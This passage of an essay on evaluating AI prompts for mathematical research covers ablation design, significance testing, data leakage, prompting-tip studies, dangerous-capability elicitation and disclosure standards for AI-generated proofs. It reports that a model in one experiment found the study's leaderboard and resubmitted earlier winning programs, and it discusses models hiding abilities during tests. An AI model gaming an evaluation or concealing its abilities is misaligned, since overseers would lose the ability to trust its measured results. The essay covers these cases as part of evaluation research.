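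| Scaffold and budget | Short prompt | Long prompt | Gain from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session, small budget | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| One session, large budget | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Team of agents, small budget | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Team of agents, large budget | 30 | 60 | 30 |

The long prompt adds 10 points on average. It adds nothing in the cheapest setting, a single session, and 30 points in the most expensive one, so a test on single sessions alone would miss this benefit. Comparing only the cheapest short-prompt run with the full arrangement could overstate it, because the whole rise from 10% to 60% might be credited to the prompt.

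Nearly half of OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt consists of instructions for organising a team, which a single session can't follow. To test that prompt, an experimenter would have to move those instructions into code and vary only the rest, such as the definitions, the list of results that don't count and the encouragement. The code should also set the same token limit for the long and short prompts, counting what subagents and checkers use, and restart any run that stops early. Otherwise the long prompt could do better just because it makes the model use more tokens. A third prompt, the same length as the long one but filled with neutral background, would show whether length itself matters.

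One pass over 20 problems takes 160 runs. If a small-budget run costs $12, the amount GPT-5.5 Pro cost per First Proof problem, and a large-budget run costs ten times as much, the pass costs about $10,600, excluding proof checking. A team that can't afford this could halve the number of runs by keeping one scaffold and varying only the text and the budget.

The team should choose the problems, the number of runs and the main comparison before it starts. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. Choosing problems by a simple rule also helps. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), a test of a workflow for olympiad problems, used the first 100 eligible problems in alphabetical order and kept every failure, so nobody could pick problems that suited the system.

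### How many problems are enough

Suppose the long prompt solves 8 of 20 problems and the short prompt solves 3 of a different 20. The gap looks large, at 40% against 15%. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would produce a result at least this extreme if the prompt made no difference and the 11 successes fell at random among the 40 runs. The probability that 8 or more land in the long-prompt arm is

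Σ C(20, *k*) × C(20, 11 − *k*) / C(40, 11), for *k* = 8 to 11,

which is 0.078. Equally extreme results in the other direction double this, so the two-sided *p* is about 0.16. The usual standard is below 0.05, and the long prompt would have needed 10 successes to the short prompt's 3 to reach it. If the true rates are 40% and 15%, each arm needs between 50 and 60 problems for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

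Running both prompts on the same 20 problems can help because neither prompt can get an easier set by luck. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, uses only the problems that one prompt solved and the other didn't, and checks whether they split between the prompts more unevenly than coin tosses would. With 8 successes against 3, the result depends on how many problems both prompts solved.

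| Solved only with the long prompt | Solved only with the short prompt | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.23 |

Twenty problems aren't quite enough, even in the best case. With 40 problems and the same proportions, the best case is 10 to 0, which lowers *p* to 0.002, compared with 0.02 for an unpaired test.

Pairing makes a comparison more precise when the same problems are hard in both arms. *AutoformBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in two scaffolds on 341 tasks in Lean. Both scaffolds solved 198 tasks, and both failed on 110. Of the other 33, one scaffold solved 20 and the other solved 13, a split that chance could easily produce (*p* is about 0.30). Because the scaffolds agreed on so many tasks, the standard error of the difference was 1.7 percentage points instead of the 3.7 that separate sets of 341 tasks would have given. Getting the same precision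 without pairing would have taken nearly five times as many tasks.

In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for an agent system to keep notes between rounds, using 30 research-level problems and the same model, prompts and budget of $100 per problem. Mathematicians who didn't know which version had written each proof passed 25 proofs from the version with structured records and 16 from the version with summaries. The versions differed on 17 problems, and the structured one won 13 of them, which gives *p* = 0.049 in a paired test. Pairing didn't strengthen the result, since an unpaired test of 25 against 16 would have given 0.025, but the paired figure is correct because both versions attempted the same problems. It is so close to 0.05 that one different verdict from the graders could have changed the conclusion.

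Repeated runs remove the luck of a single attempt, but they can't show how the prompt would do on other problems. With *m* problems and *r* runs per problem in each arm, the variance of the average difference is

(σ² + *w*/*r*) / *m*,

where σ² measures how much the prompt's true effect varies from problem to problem and *w* is the run-to-run variation in the two arms together. Suppose σ is 0.2 and *w* is 0.3. With 20 problems, the standard error is 13 percentage points for one run each, 7 points for five runs and 5 points for 25 runs. Forty problems with five runs each also give 5 points, for 200 runs per arm instead of 500. Once each problem has had a few runs, new problems are the better buy. It's a mistake to treat five runs on each of 20 problems as 100 separate problems in Fisher's test, because that makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

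### Why solved problems make poor test items

As with the cycle double cover conjecture, a published solution can leak into any rerun of the prompt that produced it. This leak does not cancel out when a long prompt is compared with a short one. If the model can recall the proof, both prompts will succeed every time and the experiment will show no effect, whatever the effect was before publication. If only the long prompt bans searching, the short one may do better because the model can look up the answer.

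Leaks are common even with ordinary contest problems. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, found strong signs that models had already seen the AIME 2024 problems. MathArena therefore uses new contests, and its leaderboard marks any model released after the contest. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* reports that a version of Grok 4 searched the web so readily that it often found write-ups of the problems it was supposed to solve on its own.

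An experiment can itself leak solutions to the model it tests. In an ablation in *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), the model in two runs found the study's own leaderboard and submitted copies of an earlier run's winning program. Smith deleted every run from the period when the leaderboard was accessible.

Fresh unpublished problems avoid most of this, but they are scarce. Each First Proof round had ten, so the three rounds together fall well short of the 50 to 60 per arm in the example above. A problem is also fully fresh only the first time it is used, because testing sends even a secret problem through the model provider's servers, and the organisers eventually publish the solution. An experimenter who needs more problems could switch off web search and use theorems from papers that appeared after the model's training data ended. This protects less well, because the authors may have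 announced a result long before the paper came out.

Fresh problems also need human graders, and graders disagree. The First Proof referees accepted four or five of GPT-5.5 Pro's ten proofs from the second round. The panel that Zhao and colleagues recruited passed three proofs by the same model in the same round. That difference of one or two problems is as large as many effects a prompt experiment looks for. The same graders should therefore mark both arms of the experiment, without knowing which prompt produced which proof.

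### Politeness, threats, personas and step-by-step instructions

The most careful experiments on prompt wording use question sets with answer keys. A group at the Wharton School has tested several popular prompting tips in a series called Prompting Science Reports. Its main test is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question 100 times in each wording and found that politeness made no difference overall. On single questions, accuracy with "please" and with "I order you to" differed by up to 60 percentage points, but sometimes one did better and sometimes the other, and the differences balanced out across the set. Luck is unlikely to explain gaps that large, because two sets of 100 independent answers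 typically differ by about 7 points if a model gets a question right half the time. Someone with one open problem therefore has a reason to run several rewordings of a prompt instead of polishing one, since the wording may matter but nobody can predict which version will help.

Threats and bribes did little either. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues added eight sentences or stories to the questions, including a $1,000 tip and a threat to kick a puppy, and tested five models with 25 trials per question. Five of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant on GPQA Diamond, and ten of 40 were on a set of engineering questions. Chance would produce about two in each set, so some effects were probably real, but most were small, and some raised scores while others lowered them. The largest gain, nearly 10 points,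 came from a story about a mother's cancer treatment and appeared in only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. A fake email threatening to shut the model down lowered the scores of two Gemini models, which responded to the email instead of answering the question.

Telling a model that it's an expert is even more common, and the invented Erdős–Straus draft earlier opened that way. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested such personas on six models. No expert persona reliably improved any model's score on GPQA Diamond, even when the expertise matched the question. On a second question set, Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better with several expert personas, but the other five models did not. When the persona came from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in more than 10 of 25 trials per question on average, usually because the persona lacked the relevant expertise.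 *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found slightly more favourable results. Expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in the persona could lower performance by almost 30 points.

The instruction to think step by step once had a much better record. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 100 papers and found strong benefits, mainly in mathematics and logic. Reasoning models gain little from it. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found gains of about 3% for o3-mini and o4-mini and a loss of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while responses took 20–80% longer. The comparison prompt told the model to answer directly without explanation, so the benefit over an ordinary prompt may be even smaller.

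Wording can also change how many tokens a model writes, with little change in accuracy. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) tested seven openings, from flattery to threats, on 570 questions. Accuracy varied by less than 3 points within each of the four models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 80% more tokens after a polite opening than after a neutral one. The experiment doesn't isolate tone, because the two rude openings also told the model to leave out extra text. It still shows why a prompt experiment has to record token counts.

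A short addition to a prompt can matter a lot when it tells the model what kind of answer to give. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, many of Grok 4's first answers gave a result without a proof. Its developer, xAI, suggested a short prompt that the company had used in training, and the model's score rose from 12% to 21%. Epoch AI notes that the 21% is not directly comparable with other models' scores and came entirely from partial credit. The prompt corrected a misunderstanding about the task, as a good success test in a research prompt should.

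### What longer inputs do to accuracy

Adding text to a prompt can make a model reason less. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models olympiad-level problems on their own and then after a long passage of Shakespeare. Accuracy fell for all five, for example from 73.8% to 64.0% for gpt-oss-120b and from 82.8% to 80.3% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. With the passage added, gpt-oss-120b also wrote less than half as many reasoning tokens. In the two models examined more closely, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems.

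The models understood the task and briefly noted that the extra text was irrelevant, but after finding an answer they checked it less. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues cut off the last 64 tokens of one model's reasoning and let it continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when given the problem alone, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. Even a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened another model's reasoning by 18%. Irrelevant passages of Shakespeare are a harsher test than a prompt whose sentences all concern the problem, but the result is a reason to cut background that the model doesn't need.

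Other studies of input length cover much longer texts than any prompt described so far. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% across five models as inputs grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Most declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens, and beyond that some collapsed while others held up. Reasoning models declined less. In *CL-bench* (2026), accuracy fell with input length at every effort setting, though raising the setting helped more on long inputs than on short ones.

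These results barely apply to a 700-word prompt, which is only about a thousand tokens. They matter more for attached papers and for the history that builds up over a long run. Attached material can also help less than expected. *AutoformBench* gave Claude Opus 5 a textbook for its 341 tasks, and the model solved 204 with the book and 200 without it. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with the book and 133 without it. Both models opened the book in more than 93% of runs, but their training had apparently already covered most of what they needed.

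### From single questions to runs lasting hours

An instruction has one chance to affect the answer to a multiple-choice question, but many chances to affect a long run. Suppose an agent decides 30 times whether to abandon a hard route, and continues 95% of the time. It gets through all 30 decisions in 21% of runs. If a prompt raises the continuation rate to 99%, the agent gets through in 74% of runs. A change of 4 percentage points would be hard to detect on a question set. The Wharton results are therefore good evidence that tips and threats don't help a model recall facts, but they can't rule out that encouragement or a ban on partial results matters in a run of several hours. The studies also used models that are now old.

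Smith's experiment is the closest thing to an ablation of a long structured prompt. An agent had 15 rounds of coding and testing to write a program that finds recurring patterns in DNA. The full prompt made it follow the steps of the scientific method, including stating a hypothesis, making a numerical prediction and comparing the prediction with the result. Other versions removed one part at a time, and a minimal one contained little more than the problem, the required format and the last attempt. Each version had ten runs with the same model, GLM-4.7.

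The minimal prompt scored 0.890 on average, compared with 0.794 for the full one. The best of fifteen fresh single attempts with the full instructions would be expected to score 0.846, using about a seventh as many tokens as the full version. Smith had preregistered the prediction that removing parts couldn't improve on the full version, so he reports the minimal prompt's higher score as exploratory. Ten runs were enough to detect the gap between the full and minimal prompts, but most differences between single parts would have needed 27 to 45 runs per version. The study shows that a carefully structured prompt can do worse than a minimal one, though it covers only one task and one model.

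That task had a quick automatic score, which favours generating many attempts and keeping the best. Structure seems to help more with research proofs, which have no such score. On the ten problems of the second First Proof round, the full RMA system passed eight, while a simple loop of criticism and revision passed four on the same $1,850 budget. With only ten problems, the difference could be due to chance (an unpaired test gives *p* of about 0.17), and RMA's developers ran the comparison themselves. But the result agrees with their larger test of structured records against summaries.

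Tools can matter more than wording or organisation. When *AutoformBench* took away the tools that let models run Lean and read its error messages, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only four of 72 problems and Gemini solved one, whereas with the tools they had solved between 36 and 45. A prompt experiment that gave only one arm access to Lean would mostly measure the effect of that access.

A scaffold that works best for one model may also add little to another. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* reports provisional scores on 50 university contest problems. With the full workflow, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 50 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved 47. With only Codex in a mode that keeps working towards a goal, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 42 more problems than Kimi K3, so it solved at least 42 without the workflow and Kimi K3 solved at most eight. In a 150-hour run on a separate set of 100 Lean problems, the workflow raised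 GPT-5.6's score from 34 to 63. The result of even a well-run ablation therefore applies only to one model on one kind of problem, and it can change with the next release.

### Evaluators looking for a ceiling

For an evaluator testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, finding the most the model can do matters more than comparing two prompts fairly, because an attacker will keep whatever works. An evaluator who stops too early may report a weak result as the model's limit.

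The scaffold around a model can also lower its score. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, deliberately use a generic scaffold so that they can compare models fairly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The lower score may be fine for ranking models, but it was a poor estimate of what the model could do.

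The British institute AISI has a checklist for elicitation experiments. Its researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, then run a pilot study. They guard against data leakage and account for differences between the tasks used to develop a method and those used to test it. They fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They also record methods that failed so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI says part of this work is still a craft, and its working group develops norms for the parts a checklist can't settle.

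It also raises the question of whose ability the test should represent. An amateur with a chatbot can't build a team of agents or judge a chemistry answer, while a well-funded group can do both. The most an attacker can get from the same model can therefore depend on the attacker's skill and resources.

METR's guidance from 2024 relies heavily on reading failed runs. Evaluators improve the agent on a separate set of development tasks, run the real test, and then sort the failures into spurious and real ones. Many spurious failures mean the elicitation isn't finished. METR also recommends a safety margin, because people may find better methods after the evaluation, and anyone who stole the model's weights could train it further.

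The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a similar provision. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign that chapter agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for serious risks. The listed methods include prompt engineering, scaffolding, tools, more computation and fine-tuning, which means training the model further for the test. The elicitation has to match what realistic attackers could manage and how people will use the model. Signatories also have to reduce the risk that a model hides its abilities during the test. The code doesn't set a number of prompts or hours, so developers and regulators have to judge how much elicitation is enough.

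Prompting is least reliable for drawing out hidden abilities. *The Elicitation Game* tested this with models whose abilities the researchers had deliberately hidden, so they knew what there was to find. The paper reports that prompting could recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the most thoroughly hidden ability in a code-writing task. An evaluator who can prompt a model but not train it may therefore underestimate what the model can do, however good the prompts are.

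### What a failed test rules out

If a model fails 20 out of 20 independent attempts at a task, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 failures out of 60, the upper limit is about 5%. An attacker who can recognise a working answer has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, even if the chance per attempt is only 1%.

These limits apply only to the prompt, scaffold, tools and budget tested. If an agent fails 60 times because its software cuts off long outputs, the result is almost no evidence of what an agent without that fault could do. More attempts with the same setup reduce the statistical uncertainty but don't show how a different setup would perform. To find that out, the evaluator has to change the setup, preferably in ways that address the failures in the logs.

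To decide when to stop revising a prompt, the evaluator can set in advance the smallest gain that would matter, such as 5 points. Equal scores for the old and new prompts don't show that the true gain is smaller than this, because the measurement may be too imprecise. If the two prompts agree as often as the two scaffolds in *AutoformBench* did, equal scores on about 100 tasks are enough to rule out a 5-point gain, but with 20 tasks an 11-point gain would still be possible.

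Trying many prompts on a small set of tasks can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and each solves half of all tasks. On 20 tasks, the best of the ten will score about 67% by luck, which looks like progress. The evaluator should set aside a second set of tasks, run only the final candidate on it, and count only the gain that appears there.

Results that plateau with one method or budget may still improve with another. Zhao and colleagues nearly doubled RMA's spending on the second First Proof round, from $1,850 to $3,571, and it still passed eight problems. Only two problems were left to gain, so this is weak evidence of a ceiling. No model finished the simulated cyberattack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who tuned prompts at 1 million would have seen no completions with any prompt. Before stopping, it's worth trying at least one much larger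 budget, one different scaffold, prompts by someone who didn't write the existing ones and, where the developer allows it, some fine-tuning.

How much of this is necessary depends on how close the result is to the threshold for concern. Suppose that threshold is solving 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. If a model solves 5%, the evaluator can reasonably stop after several different methods have each added only a point or two. If it solves 45%, one better prompt could change the conclusion, so the evaluator should either keep working or treat the model as if it had reached the threshold.

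## What to report so that results can be compared

Many of the details missing from the cases so far would have taken minutes to record at the time. OpenAI presumably knows who wrote the cycle double cover prompt and how many other problems it had tried, but readers of the proof don't. In 2026 mathematicians began asking for this kind of information. Their requests are a good basis for a standard record, though they leave out a few things needed to compare prompts.

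### What mathematicians have asked for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, asks mathematicians to add a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" to their papers. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration also warns against announcing results in press releases and blog posts without the information that others need to evaluate them. It does not specify the form of the disclosure, so a mathematician could comply by listing the model version and the number of tokens used, or by writing only that they used ChatGPT.

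The most detailed requests come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI had approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. The members are unpaid and can't make decisions for any company.

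They asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results, received over 600 replies, and published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. It asks a company to publish the following:

- for each result, the name of the model, the prompts, a chain of thought (which may be a summary), the time taken and the estimated cost of computation;
- for each problem, how exactly AI came to be used on it;
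- for a large batch of results, how the company chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

AGMAI also wants companies to formalise proofs as far as possible and state clearly how much they have formalised. The papers should go into a repository that no AI company controls and that records every change. The company should search the literature and cite whoever first introduced an idea, even if its model found the idea independently. AGMAI strongly encourages publishing the model's first output as well, which would let readers see what people fixed in the write-up.

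These requests apply only to results that the people who prompted the model don't understand. If a mathematician fully understands the paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI asks for the usual preprint, peer review and talks. That makes sense as a rule about responsibility, but people studying prompts may not get the information they need. A mathematician who studied a model's proof until they understood it could publish it without reporting the prompt or the cost, and only the looser Leiden disclosure would apply.

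Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a summit of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in October, suggests that large groups give credit by listing each participant's role, as laboratory scientists do. Headings could include investigation, validation and writing. For an AI result, the same list could show who wrote the prompt, who picked the output and who checked the proof.

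### Two releases compared with the list

The first of OpenAI's two large releases of 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, appeared about two months before AGMAI's recommendations, so OpenAI broke no promise by leaving things out. The second came afterward, in October, and OpenAI says it consulted the group and drew on its recommendations. The table is based on the two announcements and on what others have reported from the repositories.

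| AGMAI's request | August: ten results | October: 372 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | "An internal version of Astra" | Unnamed internal model, also used on Navier–Stokes |
| Prompts | None | For ten results |
| Summary of the reasoning | For all ten | For the same ten results |
| Time taken | Not stated | Not stated for each result |
| Estimated cost | Roughly $2,000, in total or per problem | An average, in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
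| How the problems were chosen | Not stated | Not stated in the announcement |
| Failures | Not stated | About 4,000 problems posed |
| Formal proof | All ten in Lean | 42% complete in Lean after four days |
| Independent repository | No, OpenAI's own | No, OpenAI's own |

In October, OpenAI reported failures better but reasoning and formal proofs worse, partly because it had so many more results to document. The ten published prompts would be more useful if readers knew how OpenAI picked them. Ten prompts drawn at random would give a fair idea of the other 362, but the prompts behind the ten most impressive results might be unusual.

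The August summaries also need some caution. Willison (2026) explains that the model used reasoning OpenAI hasn't published to reconstruct how each proof came together. Readers can't check the summaries against that reasoning, and the model might have left out hints in the prompt or approaches that failed.

The August repository documents its formal proofs more carefully. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file that lists twelve main results, with each one's location in the Lean code and the axioms it relies on. A reader who wants to check the translation into Lean can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", which makes clear that no human referee had reviewed it.

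*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October papers' results in computer science and related fields, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a formal proof "could have issues". OpenAI records changes, including the early withdrawals and repairs, in a log in the repository. Anyone repeating this audit should start with that log, since OpenAI has promised to add more formal proofs and could add prompts too.

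### What the $2,000 could mean

In August OpenAI said the "total number of tokens" behind the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Read literally, this is the total for all ten, or about $200 each. Willison took it to mean up to $2,000 per problem. His post also quotes a phrase about the problems that isn't in the announcement, so he may have seen a clearer statement elsewhere.

Either way, the figure covers the tokens needed to find the solutions and apparently leaves out problems the model failed to solve. There may have been many of these, since OpenAI called the ten "a selection". The success rates from two other OpenAI announcements suggest a possible range. In October the model produced a result on 9.3% of the problems, and Leech and colleagues give the rate from an earlier announcement as 45%. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, these rates imply the following costs per published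 result.

| Meaning of "$2,000" | No failures | 45% succeed | 9.3% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all ten solutions | $200 | $440 | $2,150 |
| For each solution | $2,000 | $4,400 | $21,500 |

The highest figure is more than 100 times the lowest. OpenAI could have removed the ambiguity with one more sentence.

### Nine fields and the reasons for them

A record for comparing results needs most of what AGMAI asks for, plus details about settings, tools and people. It should have nine fields.

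The first thing to report is the model, with its version and settings. A name isn't enough if the model is still being trained. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the company began training the model behind the Navier–Stokes result on 28 August. The agents had their solution eight days later, on 5 September. For a model in training, the record should give the date of the saved version used. It should also give the effort setting and any limits on output.

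The prompt field should contain the full text, including the developer's standing instructions, attached files and whatever a lead agent told its subagents. It should also record who wrote each part and what that person knew about the problem. If a company has hundreds of results from prompts that share a template, it can publish the template once and list only the parts that change.

Reports should also describe the scaffold, the tools and web access, because the prompt text alone isn't sufficient. In the cycle double cover prompt, for example, OpenAI tells the model to use "multiagent v2" without explaining what that is. Someone using the same prompt with different software would be running a different experiment. If the agents could search the web, a list of the pages they opened would help readers judge how much of the proof is new.

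Reports of computing effort should give the number of agents and the number of tokens. These counts should include subagents, checkers and abandoned routes. Time alone can mislead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) gives the time for Navier–Stokes as "just 88 hours", but if all 10,000 agents had worked throughout, that would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work by a single agent. Dollar figures go out of date when prices change. Converting to subscription hours is vaguer still, since Leech and colleagues' token estimate for the October results spans a factor of 20.

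The field for attempts and failures should list every problem tried with the same arrangement and the number of attempts at each. AGMAI asks only about failures on problems of comparable difficulty. That restriction is meant to keep the count fair, but it lets the company decide which problems are comparable, and a problem can easily look harder after a model has failed on it. A full list lets readers judge comparability themselves.

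Teams should log human interventions during the run, with times and exact wording. The Stack reported that OpenAI kept no such log for its first First Proof attempts. In a separate field for the selection rule, the team should explain why it tried this problem and how it chose which output to publish. OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes sets a good example by disclosing that rumours of solutions to two prize problems had prompted the effort. Such a rumour is a kind of hint, since it suggests that a solution is within reach, and few readers would have guessed it otherwise.

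"Checked in Lean" is too short an entry for the verification field. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, says that about 290 of the October results come with Lean code. In around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but the accompanying code proves only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who sees the code next to the paper could easily assume that it does.

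Even a short Lean statement can be wrong. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Lean accepts the statement, though nobody could prove it. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Compiling the code can also be difficult. According to Xena, the 13 million lines that Claude wrote for Fermat's Last Theorem required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The record should therefore include who compared the Lean statement with the paper, who compiled the code, and which parts of the argument the code covers.

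The last field gives the dates of the first prompt and the finished result, which can settle a dispute over priority. When Tristan Buckmaster learned that OpenAI was working on a problem close to his, he asked when it had sent its first prompt. By his account, he got no direct answer for some time. The two sides eventually agreed that the prompt had been sent within the past few days, after news of his work had reached the company. The dates also show which papers a model could have found online.

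### The record for the cycle double cover run

The cycle double cover run is one of the better documented cases, since OpenAI published the whole prompt. The record still has large gaps.

| Field | What is public | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Exact version, effort setting, output limits |
| Prompt and author | Full text, about 700 words | Who wrote it, whether it came from a template, what the root agent told the subagents |
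| Scaffold, tools and web access | "Multiagent v2"; web search for background only | How the scaffold works, other tools, pages the agents read |
| Agents and tokens | 64 subagents, just under an hour | Tokens and cost |
| Attempts and failures | One success | Earlier attempts, other problems tried with the same prompt |
| Human interventions | Codex wrote up the proof | Whether anyone stepped in during the run or corrected the write-up |
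| Selection rule | Nothing | Why OpenAI chose this problem and this output |
| Verification | Specialists confirmed the proof; several independent Lean versions | Nothing important |
| Date | Published in July 2026 | Dates of the first prompt and of the successful run |

The verification row is almost complete because outsiders could do that work themselves. Only OpenAI can fill in most of the other rows. The number of attempts matters most to someone considering reusing the prompt. One success in a single attempt would be compatible with almost any success rate. If OpenAI succeeded once in 50 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be 0.05% to about 11%, and a user should expect to need many runs.

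### Two labs that each solved ten problems

Suppose two labs each announce that their model has solved ten open problems. The figures below are invented.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 10 | 10 |
| Problems attempted | 12 | 1,000 |
| Spending per problem | $100,000 | $200 |
| Share solved | 83% | 1% |
| Total spending | $1.2 million | $200,000 |
| Spending per solution | $120,000 | $20,000 |

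Someone with one important problem and $100,000 would prefer Lab A's arrangement, provided the problem resembles those Lab A tried. If they had a thousand problems and $200,000, they would prefer Lab B's, because that budget would cover only two attempts with Lab A's.

The table doesn't show which lab has the better model. Lab A may have picked easier problems, or it may have succeeded by spending 500 times as much on each. It would help a lot to know how much Lab A had spent on each problem by the time it was solved. If seven of its ten solutions came within the first $200, then at Lab B's budget it would still have solved 58% of its problems, so either its model is better or its problems are easier. If every solution took more than $50,000, the budget probably explains much of the difference. A scaffold can log this spending automatically, and anyone reporting on many problems should include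 it.

OpenAI's own results differ about as much as those of the invented labs. The tokens it spent on Navier–Stokes would have been enough for at least 6,500 attempts like those in October, which would have led to about 600 published results at October's success rate. Navier–Stokes wouldn't have been among them if that problem needed the larger effort.

The fall from 45% to 9% is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI may have moved on to harder problems, spent less on each, or changed what it counted as a result, so the two percentages alone can't show whether the model got better or worse at mathematics.

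### Objections to full disclosure

Companies compete on prompts and scaffolds, so they have a reason to keep them secret. But a competitor would learn very little about their methods from most of the record, such as the number of problems tried, the tokens used or the date of the first prompt. For the prompt itself, a company could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text, and release the text a year later. Anyone could then confirm that the text hadn't changed, but readers couldn't check it for hints until its release.

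The secrecy argument also fits poorly with how OpenAI describes its results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, about its 26 October release, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Raw laboratory data is hard to use without a description of the experiment, and the prompt and the number of attempts are part of that description.

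The risk of misuse is a better reason to withhold a prompt. A prompt that reliably finds weaknesses in ciphers or designs dangerous molecules could help an attacker. The developer can withhold the text of such a prompt, state its length and author, and let a trusted evaluator read it. The other eight fields can usually stay public. Misuse is no reason to withhold a prompt for a problem in graph theory, and it is a weak reason even for some sensitive work. The five messages in Anthropic's cipher project contained no mathematics, so publishing them gave attackers no technical help.

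Prompts are worth publishing even though they may not work on the next model, because they help explain a past result. A hint in the prompt, for example, affects how much credit the model deserves, even if nobody uses that prompt again. An old prompt is still worth testing before it is reused, and if prompts do stop working on newer models, it becomes more important to record the exact model version.

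Reporting a single chat takes little work, even for a small team. Liam Price's proof of the Erdős conjecture on primitive sets already has public entries for the model, the prompt, the running time and the people who checked it. The main missing detail is how many other problems he had tried, which he could state in a sentence. A team with a large scaffold has more to report, but the software can record tokens, tool calls and times. AGMAI's requests for formal proofs and literature searches take far more work, but they are addressed to AI companies, which have the resources to meet them. Someone working alone could write "not formalised".

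If nobody outside a company can run its unreleased model, readers have to trust the company's account of failures and interventions, however complete the record looks. AGMAI opens its recommendations by asking companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models" that other scientists can't use. It offers the rest of its advice because companies run such tests anyway.

OpenAI published the October results a week later. The next day AHM (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics, accused it of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's position and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. OpenAI's reply, in the announcement itself, is that testing internal models on mathematics helps it develop better tools for scientists and that it is working to release the model responsibly.

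OpenAI's reason justifies testing unreleased models on some mathematics, but not necessarily on famous open problems. Problems with unpublished solutions, like those in First Proof, would also show whether a model is improving, but they are scarce and can't show whether it can go beyond what people already know. Stopping tests of unreleased models on open problems would also delay correct proofs, which mathematicians can check and use without access to the model. An unreleased model is therefore an acceptable source of proofs, but a poor basis for claims about what it can do or what the prompt contributed.

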